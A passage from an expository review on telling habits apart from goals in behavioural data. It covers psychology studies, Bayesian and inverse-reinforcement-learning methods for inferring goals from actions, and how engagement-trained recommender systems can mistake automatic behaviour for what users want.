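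Ouellette and Wood inferred habit from past behaviour, whereas Hagger and colleagues used studies that had measured habit more directly. Hagger's team confirmed that habit predicted behaviour better for actions that easily become habits, but found that intention predicted those actions just as well as it predicted others. Intention mattered more for drinking alcohol, although they had expected it to matter less. They also found that habit accounted for only about a quarter of the link between past and future behaviour, which is another reason not to equate frequency with habit.

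Hagger and colleagues caution that their test was coarse because it classified each behaviour as a whole, although one participant in a study may have a firm habit of taking the bus while another is trying it for the first time. Individual studies of exercise are also inconclusive. In *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, more past behaviour or stronger habit was associated with a weaker link between intention and action in seven of 14 tests and a stronger link in four.

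Sheeran, Godin and colleagues (2017) tried to reconcile these results in *Paradoxical Effects of Experience*, a study of blood donors. They proposed that the link between intention and behaviour follows an inverted U as experience grows. Early experience makes intentions more stable, so they predict behaviour better, but further repetition makes the behaviour automatic, so intentions predict it less well. The donors' behaviour fitted this curve, but blood donation is an odd place to look for the decline, since Ouellette and Wood had used it as an example of something people do too seldom to form a habit. The decline may instead arise because nearly all experienced donors firmly intend to give again, so their intentions vary too little to correlate strongly with what they do.

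People may still be acting as they intend when the link between intention and action is weak. A woman who runs every morning out of habit always means to run, but she goes whether she is eager or can barely be bothered, so the strength of her intention predicts little. The teacher who automatically orders noodle soup while intending to cook also has an intention that predicts little, but in that case the habit opposes the intention. A systematic review of 52 studies found mixed support for the idea that habit weakens the link, and drew a similar distinction between an intention's strength and its direction. Habit can carry people through when a favourable intention weakens. People can also override a habit they oppose, but the habit tends to win when their self-control is low.

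A habit that serves an intention may help people act on it. Conner and Norman found that, among people who strongly intended to take precautions against COVID-19, those with stronger habits were more likely to take them. *From Intention to Enactment* followed Chinese undergraduates who intended to exercise regularly. More than a third did not later report exercising regularly, and those who did had more automatic exercise habits and more definite plans. Neither study shows that habit caused the difference, since people who find it easy to act may also form habits more easily.

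### What an assistant can infer from inaction

These rates make it possible to estimate how much an assistant should learn from seeing nothing happen. Suppose it is 70% sure that a user intends to exercise, which is about the share of intenders in the 2023 analysis. It then sees no exercise. Out of 1,000 such users, 700 intend to exercise, and at a gap of 47.6% about 333 of them will fail to. Of the 300 who do not intend to, 86% will not exercise, which is about 258. That makes 591 inactive users, and 333 of them, or 56%, had intended to exercise. As a formula:

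0.70 × 0.476 ÷ (0.70 × 0.476 + 0.30 × 0.861) ≈ 0.56

The assistant should lower its estimate from 70% to 56%, which still means the user probably intends to exercise. With the rates from the 2013 analysis, the estimate would be 54%. Seeing the user exercise would be much stronger evidence, raising the estimate to about 90%, because people who don't intend to exercise rarely do.

The result depends on what counts as inaction. The 2013 analysis counted people as failing if they fell short of the guidelines, so some of the "inactive" intenders were presumably doing a little exercise. Doing none at all could be stronger evidence that someone doesn't intend to exercise. To use invented fractions, if half of the intenders who fell short had done some exercise, but only a quarter of the non-intenders who fell short had, seeing none would lower the estimate to 46%. The conclusion is therefore less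 certain for someone who does no exercise.

Repeated inaction is harder to interpret. If each month were independent of the last, three inactive months would lower the estimate from 70% to 28%. But someone who can't exercise in March because of a new baby will probably have the same problem in April. If the obstacle never changes, the second and third months provide no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 56%. An assistant that treated every inactive month as new evidence would give up on the goal too soon.

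The rates also describe differences between people, and Jekauc and colleagues warn that such figures may not describe what one person does over time. A user's own record is a better guide where one exists. If a user has followed through on nine of their last ten plans to exercise, the assistant can replace the 47.6% failure rate with 10%. With everything else the same, one missed session then lowers its estimate from 70% to 21%. For this user, inaction is good evidence that the plan has changed, but weaker evidence about the goal, because a person can give up on exercising this week and still want to get fit.

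## Why a log alone cannot separate habit from goal

Like the smart pantry's eating data, a log of habitual behaviour can support good forecasts without showing what the person wants. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), which describes a system that simulates daily human life, reports that habitual behaviour is hard to tell from goal-directed behaviour by observation alone. The paper therefore drew its 571 examples of habitual behaviour from habit questionnaires, psychological studies and existing datasets.

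### Inferring goals from choices

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict what people will do given their beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which work back from actions to beliefs and goals. In machine learning, the main inverse method is inverse reinforcement learning. It searches for a reward function, a numerical score for each action in each situation, under which the observed behaviour makes sense. A related method, Bayesian inverse planning, gives each possible goal a starting probability and updates it as the person acts:

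P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The probability that someone has a goal, given what they did, is proportional to the probability that a person with that goal would do it, multiplied by the goal's starting probability. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make this inference quickly by rewarding them for proposing goals that make the observed actions likely. If two goals make the actions equally likely, only their starting probabilities can separate them.

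The calculation needs a forward model to say how likely each action is under each goal. As Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, explain, Bayesian inverse planning assumes that people act rationally. In practice, researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often, though not always. The standard formula, called softmax, gives the probability of choosing option A over option B as:

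P(A) = e^(βV_A) ÷ (e^(βV_A) + e^(βV_B))

V_A and V_B are the values the person places on the two options, and β is how strongly those values affect the choice. The person chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the option they value more when β is very large.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula independently. Economists assume that a person always picks the best option, and that the choices look random because the person cares about things the analyst can't see. Machine-learning researchers often treat the randomness as noise in the person's choosing.

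The assumption can work well. Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and according to Rawat and Rust this improved route quality by 16–24%. Most drivers want to reach their destination and know roughly how to get there, so their choices are good evidence of what they want. But if a driver took an old route out of habit, the method would also count that trip as evidence that the driver likes the route.

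### Adding a habit term

It is easier to add habit to the formula if the choice is written as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. Log-odds of 2.94 mean odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% chance of choosing A. Under softmax, the log-odds are simply βΔV, where ΔV is the difference in value, V_A − V_B. Habit can enter as a second term:

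log-odds of A over B = βΔV + κ(H_A − H_B)

H_A is a running average of the person's past choices of A in this setting. After each choice, it moves a small, fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if they chose A and towards 0 if they didn't. H_B does the same for B. κ (kappa) measures how strongly past choices influence the next one. Two people with the same history have the same H_A and H_B, but their κ can differ if only one of them has a habit.

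Suppose the accountant and the teacher now each order noodle soup (A) on 95% of Thursdays and cook (B) on the rest. The accountant has no habit and much prefers the soup. The teacher would mildly prefer to cook, but habit leads him to order. His running averages are about 0.95 for soup and 0.05 for cooking, so a κ of about 3.8 gives a habit term of 3.44.

| | Accountant | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Value term, βΔV | 2.94 | −0.50 |
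| Habit term, κ(H_A − H_B) | 0 | 3.44 |
| Total log-odds | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Chance of ordering soup at home | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of ordering soup in a new setting | 95% | 38% |

The last row shows how often each would order soup during a month in another city, where nothing triggers the teacher's habit. If their preferences stay the same, the accountant still orders it 95% of the time, but the teacher only about 38%.

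The log from home gives the assistant only one number, 2.94, to divide between two unknowns, habit and goal. Logging more Thursdays would make the total more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it. The assistant can forecast next Thursday's order without knowing the split, but it needs the split to plan for the month away.

Economists face a similar problem when they predict the effects of a new policy. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that its sales records contained little direct evidence of how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers estimated what car owners valued, then simulated their choices under different taxes. If the researchers had mistaken many habitual purchases for evidence of taste, those simulations could have been wrong even though the model fitted past sales.

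A very detailed log might offer one more clue. If the teacher happens to cook for several weeks, his habit weakens and he becomes more likely to cook again, whereas the accountant's choices do not affect her later ones. His cooking weeks should therefore cluster more than hers. But school holidays or a passing craze for curry would also produce clusters.

Experiments provide some evidence that repetition affects choice separately from value. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, had 70 people make four moves across a grid on each of 320 trials, collecting points to match a target. Because the target kept changing, a highlighted default route was among the best in only 44% of trials, but participants took it in 54%. A model that combined expected reward with past repetition explained their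 choices better than models based on reward alone or on a fixed preference for the default.

Their model differs slightly from the one above because it counts all past uses of a route instead of keeping a running average. For each route, it adds a starting count to the number of past uses, then multiplies the sum by a score for expected reward. Suppose someone has taken one route 19 times and another once, and the two now offer equal rewards. With a starting count of 1, the familiar route is 10 times as likely as the other (20 ÷ 2). With a starting count of 100, it is only about 1.2 times as likely (119 ÷ 101). The starting count therefore controls the strength of the repetition bias, much as κ does. The researchers' estimates of it implied almost no repetition bias in some participants and a strong one in others.

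The result is suggestive, but Legler and colleagues were not testing whether people formed habits. Participants' use of the default rose from 53% in the first half to 55% in the second, but the increase was not statistically significant. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* likewise reports that people were more likely to repeat choices they had made often, whatever the reward, though reward had a larger effect than repetition.

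### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Adding a habit term requires an assumption about how habit works. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be learned from behaviour without any such assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which includes all of the person's biases and turns the reward into behaviour, which is all the observer sees.

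Any reward function can fit any behaviour. The proof pairs any chosen reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the teacher in another city helps only with further assumptions. He might love soup at home, dislike it elsewhere, and behave the same way in both cities.

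Even when people are perfectly rational, their behaviour determines their reward function only up to a "potential", a score attached to each situation (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). One can add to each action's reward the discounted score of the situation it leads to and subtract the score of the situation it starts from. The scores of intermediate situations cancel over a sequence of actions, so the best action does not change. This ambiguity does little harm while the environment stays the same, because the best actions are the same under every version of the reward. Mistaking a habit for a preference is worse, because the assistant may then recommend something the person does not want.

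Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the teacher's behaviour does not rule out useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it down. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are that he wants nothing and just acts as he does, that he wants precisely what he does at each moment and always succeeds, or that he wants to avoid everything he does and always fails. Each needs only a description of his behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No rival can be much shorter, since every full explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour.

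The true explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify what the teacher prefers, how strong his habit is and what triggers it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. Their result about opposite values is firmer. If we reverse everything a person values in any explanation, and assume that they choose whatever serves the reversed values worst, the predicted behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't tell whether the teacher loves or hates cooking by choosing the simplest explanation.

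Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds for any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign. They concede that program length depends on the language, and that someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. They also address the objection that people regularly infer one another's motives and often agree, without wondering whether a friend secretly wants the opposite of everything they do. They reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation alone could not have taught them these.

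An assistant may still be able to infer goals despite this result, but it has to get some of its assumptions from outside the log. It can use common sense to rule out the idea that the teacher wants to fail at everything. Common sense is less useful for deciding whether he likes soup or would rather cook, because both are ordinary things to want.

### Assuming or learning the bias

One solution is to build a particular bias into the forward model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, giving the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

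Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. In the simplest version, a reward delayed by d days is worth 1 ÷ (1 + d) of its immediate value. Someone who discounts this way would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them now. If both payments were 30 days further off, they would choose the $110, which would be worth about $3.44 to them now, against $3.23 for the $100. A person can therefore sincerely plan to wait for the larger reward, then take the smaller one when it becomes available.

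The researchers applied the model to an imaginary character choosing where to eat. She goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model that includes temptation gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because some routes take her close to the doughnut shop and she may have given in. In a related experiment, 120 people judged why a character had ended up at the doughnut shop or had taken a longer route to avoid it. They rated temptation as the most plausible kind of explanation.

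59% is a suitably cautious estimate from three meals. But the approach works only if the builders include the right bias. The model includes temptation but not habit, so it might attribute the teacher's soup order to temptation even when he orders out of habit, without any craving. A two-system model of engagement makes a similar assumption about impulsive use of online platforms.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI system that concluded this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

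Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated people with various biases moving around a grid towards rewards. In some tasks, they gave the learning system the simulated person's goals so it could learn how that person pursued them. The system then used this to infer the person's goals in other tasks. They scored each method by the share of the available reward a system would collect if it acted on the inferred goals.

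On average, this method scored 90%. The same kind of neural network scored 67% when trained to assume that people act perfectly and 80% when trained to assume the softmax rule. Without any known goals, the network scored 86% if it started by assuming near-perfect behaviour and then adjusted. With neither known goals nor that starting assumption, it scored only 3%, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

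However, learning the planner meant approximating it with a neural network, which lowered its score. For a simulated person who acted perfectly, the network scored 87%, while an exact planner scored 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, but their detailed results are more mixed. For biased people who acted without randomness, an exact planner that wrongly assumed perfect behaviour scored 88–99%, higher than the learned one's 81–92%. But when people who discounted hyperbolically also acted somewhat randomly, the exact planner scored about 48% and the learned one about 99%. The better method therefore depends on how consistently people behave, though these results come from a 2019 study of simulated people.

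The idea is also hard to apply to habit because Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That may be reasonable for shortsightedness, but a habit is tied to a particular setting. An assistant that knows the teacher wants to catch the 8:10 train could watch how he gets to the station, but it would learn little about how strongly a Thursday evening at home triggers a soup order. It would need to see him pursue a known goal in the setting that triggers the habit, for instance on a Thursday evening when he has said he wants to cook.

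Later work has relaxed other assumptions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allowed for limits on how far ahead people look, which vary with the situation. Their method predicted 65% of people's actions in a road-crossing game, up from 55% for a standard method, and 72% in a driving game, up from 63%. The values it inferred were consistent with those from the standard method, so the improvement came mainly from a better account of how people plan, and it doesn't show that the inferred values are right.

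In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. They proved that some methods are guaranteed to work for certain kinds of learner, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. A new user of a delivery app might be such a learner, since their early orders partly reflect which restaurants they have found so far.

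A bias can make preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would avoid a dangerous hole whichever of two nearby rewards they preferred, so their path reveals nothing about the preference. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger reward, which does reveal it. A strong habit is less helpful, because someone who does the same thing whether they mildly like or mildly dislike it reveals little about their preference.

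### Changing what the outcome is worth

Researchers can learn more by changing the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version, the outcome-devaluation test. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less appealing by letting the rat eat its fill or pairing the food with nausea. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing does. A moderately trained rat presses less for the food it no longer wants. After extensive training, rats keep pressing, which researchers take as evidence of habit. The popcorn study was an everyday version of this test. The popcorn was stale, and habitual eaters ate less of it only outside the cinema.

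This kind of test works when the observer knows how much people value the outcome afterwards, and not only that its value has dropped. This is why it mattered that people in the popcorn study said they disliked the stale popcorn. In the choice model, suppose a price rise lowers the value term by 1 for both the accountant and the teacher. Their log-odds both fall from 2.94 to 1.94, so each now orders soup 87% of the time, and the assistant has learned nothing about which of them has the habit. Suppose instead that the restaurant changes its recipe, and both now say they would rather cook. If this puts the value term at −1 for each of them, the accountant's chance of ordering falls to 27%, while the teacher's falls only to 92%, at least until his habit weakens.

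Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce habits in people through laboratory training. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the evidence, only one published experiment had shown that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. They tried to produce the effect five times, including two close replications of that experiment. In one replication, people pressed keys for Fritos or M&Ms, either on one day or over three, and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. The one-day group averaged about 1,900 presses and the three-day group about 8,600. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, and the extra training made no detectable difference.

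The second replication had the same result, although the three-day group averaged more than 11,000 presses. People in that group were more likely to say they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but they were just as quick to stop working for a snack they no longer wanted. So an action can feel more automatic without becoming less responsive to a person's goals. This is another reason to be cautious about surveys that measure habit by how automatic an action feels.

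These failures don't show that people lack habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports another failure and suggests that people may need weeks or months of repetition to form one. Participants who reported more automaticity made more habitual slips, so self-reports may still be informative. De Wit and colleagues also warn that someone who keeps responding after devaluation may have a strong habit or be poor at acting on their goals, and the test alone can't distinguish the two.

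Researchers have since had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game-like mobile app that people trained on in their everyday lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, but the more engaged participants were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had received more training and rewards. If the same is true of other apps, heavy use would be a poor sign of habit.

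*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a laboratory task that produces habit-like responses in about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another, and they have not yet tested whether the results match people's habits in daily life. These methods are promising for psychologists, but an assistant would learn more from natural devaluations, such as a favourite restaurant changing its recipe.

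*Bad habits–good goals?* places each response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control, so it may also be a mistake to ask whether an action is a habit or not. In the choice model, most people would have both a value term and a habit term, and it is more useful to ask how large each one is.

### How economists separate inertia from taste

Economists call people's tendency to stay with an earlier choice "inertia." Handel's 2013 study of health insurance at a large firm separated inertia from taste by comparing new and existing employees. Existing employees kept their old plan unless they switched, while new employees had no earlier plan at the firm and had to choose one. If the two groups want similar things and face the same plans and prices, a difference between their choices reflects inertia.

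Comparing new employees with existing ones depends on the groups being similar. New employees may be younger and healthier, and so want different insurance, which is why economists try to adjust for such differences. Inertia also has causes other than habit. An employee may keep an old plan because switching takes an hour of paperwork, or because they never noticed that the prices had changed. A delivery service that compared new customers with old ones could likewise learn that a repeated order reflects more than taste, but not that habit explains the rest.

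When a household keeps buying the same brand, its past purchases may be making the next one more likely, or it may simply like the brand. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi studied household purchases of margarine and orange juice in 2010 and found that past purchases still affected which brand people bought after allowing for differences in taste between households. They favoured loyalty as the explanation, meaning that households came to prefer a brand through buying or using it. If so, an apparent habit may partly be a preference that repetition has created, and an assistant shouldn't assume that the person wants to be rid of it.

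Temporary price changes can help distinguish habit from goal because they affect choices for reasons unrelated to a shopper's tastes. If the price rise that cut both customers' soup orders to 87% lasts for many months, the accountant stays at 87%. Each time the teacher cooks, his soup habit weakens and a cooking habit grows, so he cooks more often. With the numbers used above, he eventually almost stops ordering soup. When the old price returns, the accountant goes back to 95%, but the teacher still orders soup only about 1% of the time.

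A delivery service already has records of its prices, so it could look for this pattern without running an experiment. It would still have to assume that the teacher's tastes had stayed the same, since he might have come to enjoy cooking during those months. Moving home and other life changes can also break a habit, but they often alter what people want at the same time.

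## What happens when recommender systems learn from automatic behaviour

A delivery service that mistakes a habit for a preference can repeat the mistake only when someone orders dinner, but a video app may choose hundreds of items a day for a heavy user, and it learns from the response to each one. If people watch some videos without really wanting to, the app will show them more like those. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this happens. They assume the company means well, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour.

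### A model of a scrolling session

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive system and a reflective one. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and the impulsive system reacts first. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, an item appeals to the impulsive system, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay.

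While the reflective system is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item. After each item it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time the user could spend on something else worth W.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective system has had enough. Since this happens with probability 1 − q after each item, the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase, the user would rather leave but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive system. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases gives:

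expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system also decides whether to open the app, using knowledge of how the impulsive system behaves. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W = 1 and v = 1.5. One user has a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 2/3. She is interested for five items on average and then scrolls through two more, so her benefit is 5 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = 0.5. Another user has a feed with q = 6/7 and p = 0. He is interested for seven items on average and leaves as soon as he loses interest, so his benefit is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. Both average seven items per session, but his benefit is seven times hers.

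A company can sometimes learn more from a complete record of session lengths than from the average alone, as with these two users, whose sessions vary in different ways. In other cases the full record doesn't help, because swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. If v is 3, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 2/3 gives a benefit of 8, while one with q = 2/3 and p = 0.8 gives a benefit of 2, yet the company could not distinguish them by session length, however many sessions it recorded.

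### Sudden quitting, and when impulsive appeal helps

Suppose engineers keep testing changes that make the first user's feed more moreish, while q stays at 0.8 and v at 1.5.

| Moreishness, p | Average items per session | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Up to p = 5/7, every increase in p lengthens her sessions and looks like an improvement. Above that, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when feeds differ only in moreishness, the one with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. They compare quitting past this point to heavy users going "cold turkey" and deleting their accounts.

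The prediction depends on the reflective system deciding whether to open the app, but a habit of opening it can bypass that decision. Someone who opens the app whenever they sit down on the bus may keep doing so long after it has stopped being worth their time, and the company would never see the warning. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work, though they note that it may play a major role in overconsumption.

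A good feed can still have some impulsive appeal, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 1.5 + p and q is still 0.8. The user's benefit then rises from 2.5 at p = 0 to about 4.0 at p = 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 items. As p increases further, sessions get longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero at p = 0.87, where sessions average nearly 12 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only up to p = 0.55.

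Engagement can also mislead when p is zero. A series of five short repair videos worth 1.5 each gives a benefit of 2.5. If someone pads it to ten videos worth 1.1 each, engagement doubles and the benefit falls to 1. In the model, whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than some alternative, it is either more moreish than that alternative or holds the user's interest for longer with less value per item. Maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

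Adding thumbnails to a menu of recommendations makes an impulsive click more likely. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one impulsive click is 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten. More thumbnails also give the reflective system better options, so the best number depends on the content. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the number that maximises engagement tends to be larger than the number that is best for the user, but they also constructed a case in which it is smaller.

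### Quick and slow choices on Facebook

The model shows only that learning from automatic behaviour could go wrong. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that it does by studying a bias people may not know they have. People tend to favour members of their own group more when they choose quickly, so a system trained on quick choices should favour users' own groups more than one trained on slow choices, even if the users would not want it to.

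Facebook's News Feed ranks posts from a user's existing friends, which people mostly scroll through quickly. Its People You May Know feature suggests new friends, which people usually give more thought. In a survey about both features, 300 users reported more deliberation over friend suggestions on all nine measures, but the overall difference was a modest 0.22 standard deviations.

In the main study, 662 American users shared their screens while research staff recorded the first 60 posts in each News Feed. Users rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post, and the posts they wanted more tended to rank higher. But among posts that users wanted equally, those from friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher, even though users' ratings showed no significant preference for these friends' posts. For friend suggestions, the researchers detected no bias among 436 users and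 could rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.2 places.

They then repeated the study with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. Posts by friends of the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher in the News Feed. For friend suggestions, the estimated advantage was only about 0.2 places, but the estimate was noisy enough to be consistent with an advantage of 0.8.

In a smaller group of 104 Americans, friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. Facebook's ranking was therefore more skewed towards friends of their own race than users' wishes were, but less skewed than their behaviour, as one would expect if it had learned from both their tastes and their automatic reactions.

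Facebook's two systems differ in many ways besides how quickly people respond to them. For friend suggestions, the researchers also had to adjust for how familiar each person was to the user, which is not the same as how much the user wanted the suggestion. They therefore ran an experiment in which they could directly control how quickly people chose. They asked 981 people to choose four films from recommendations by strangers, whose names signalled their race and gender. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so the names were unrelated to the films.

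In an experiment on choosing films, some participants had 15 minutes, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the person recommending it belonged to their own group, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one ranking system on each set of choices. The system trained on unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations about one place higher than others, and the one trained on rushed choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

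A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives weaker support. Neither the rushed nor the unhurried choices were significantly biased, and the estimated bias was slightly smaller in the rushed group. Yet the ranking system trained on rushed choices favoured own-group recommendations by 3.3 places, compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unhurried choices. This is partly because a ranking system averages over many similar choices, which can expose a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. Ranking can also turn a tiny difference in predicted clicks into a gap of several places. But neither effect explains why the rushed choices, which were no more biased, produced the more biased ranking, so the case for automaticity rests mainly on the first experiment and the Facebook data.

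None of these studies measured habit in the strict sense, since no familiar situation need have triggered a rushed choice.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. By April 2023, Twitter was ranking tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked users questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

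The newest tweets were a useful baseline because people choose whom to follow, so if users liked angry accounts, both sets would be angry. Compared with that baseline, the ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the user's political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the ranking to leave people happier and calmer, since companies want users to come back.

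Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed, so by the standard of revealed preference, they favoured it. A company that looked only at its logs would have had no reason to suspect that users didn't want the political tweets.

X (formerly Twitter) seems to have a similar problem. Researchers surveyed 715 of its users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their algorithmic "For You" feeds with posts from accounts they followed. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be promoted into the For You feed than posts that matched them. The researchers blame the emphasis on engagement, because people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. However, a post that conflicts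 with someone's values is not necessarily unwelcome, since a campaigner, for example, may want to read the other side's arguments.

Anger and temptation could explain much of this without any habit. The best evidence about habit comes from an experiment on phone use, *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. Paying people to use social media less reduced their use even after the payments stopped, which suggests that it is habit-forming. People also used it less when they could limit their own future screen time, which suggests that they had been using it more than they wanted. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That number depends on their model of how people choose, but even half that share would put a lot of unwanted behaviour into the logs recommenders learn from.

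Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommenders trained to predict engagement learn automatic behaviour especially well because it is easier to predict. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person. The argument is plausible, but the paper presents no new data, and people endorse many of their predictable actions, such as checking the weather before work.

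Lerman also stresses that recommendations influence the behaviour the system learns from next. Suppose a delivery app puts noodle soup at the top of the teacher's screen every Thursday at seven. This makes it easier for him to order without thinking of cooking. Each order strengthens both his habit and the app's inference that he likes soup.

### Anchoring behaviour to survey answers

Recommender systems could ask people what they want, but surveys produce far less data than clicks. Kleinberg et al. suggest using a small survey to learn when behaviour is misleading, then applying the findings to everyone. If 50-year-old owners of smart pantries say they regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes regret it much less, the pantry could restock differently for each group without asking every owner. However, it would treat all 50-year-olds alike unless it had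 other information about them.

Agan and colleagues describe how to build such a correction into a ranking. Researchers ask a sample of users how much they want to see certain posts and compare the answers with how often people click on those posts. They then train a model to predict the difference from the features of the user and the post, and add the predicted difference to each post's click score. If two posts each have a click score of 0.6, and the predicted differences are −0.2 for the first and +0.1 for the second, the corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.7. Nobody has to specify in advance which groups or topics the bias affects.

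According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and include the predictions in their rankings, and that this can make users more likely to stay. But engagement still dominates the rankings.

Some behaviours may be better evidence than others of what users value, which would reduce the need for surveys. For example, people usually put more thought into writing a comment than into lingering on a video. In 2021, Milli, Belli and Hardt described how to combine such signals once designers know which ones are more revealing. Agan and colleagues propose measuring how automatic each behaviour is and using the differences to estimate what people would choose with full deliberation.

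Estimating the bias at lower levels of automaticity requires extrapolating beyond the data. In an invented example, a ranking based on a behaviour scored 8 for automaticity has a bias of six places, and one based on a behaviour scored 5 has a bias of three. If the relationship is a straight line, the bias disappears at a score of 2. If the relationship flattens out at lower scores, some bias remains however carefully people choose. Kleinberg et al. point out that the data are not enough to determine which is right, and that psychologists rarely state their theories precisely enough to help.

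X's ranking gives particular weight to replies, which take more effort than scrolling, but people often reply because a post has made them angry. Giving more weight to effortful behaviour could therefore promote more posts that users say they don't value.

### What these corrections cost

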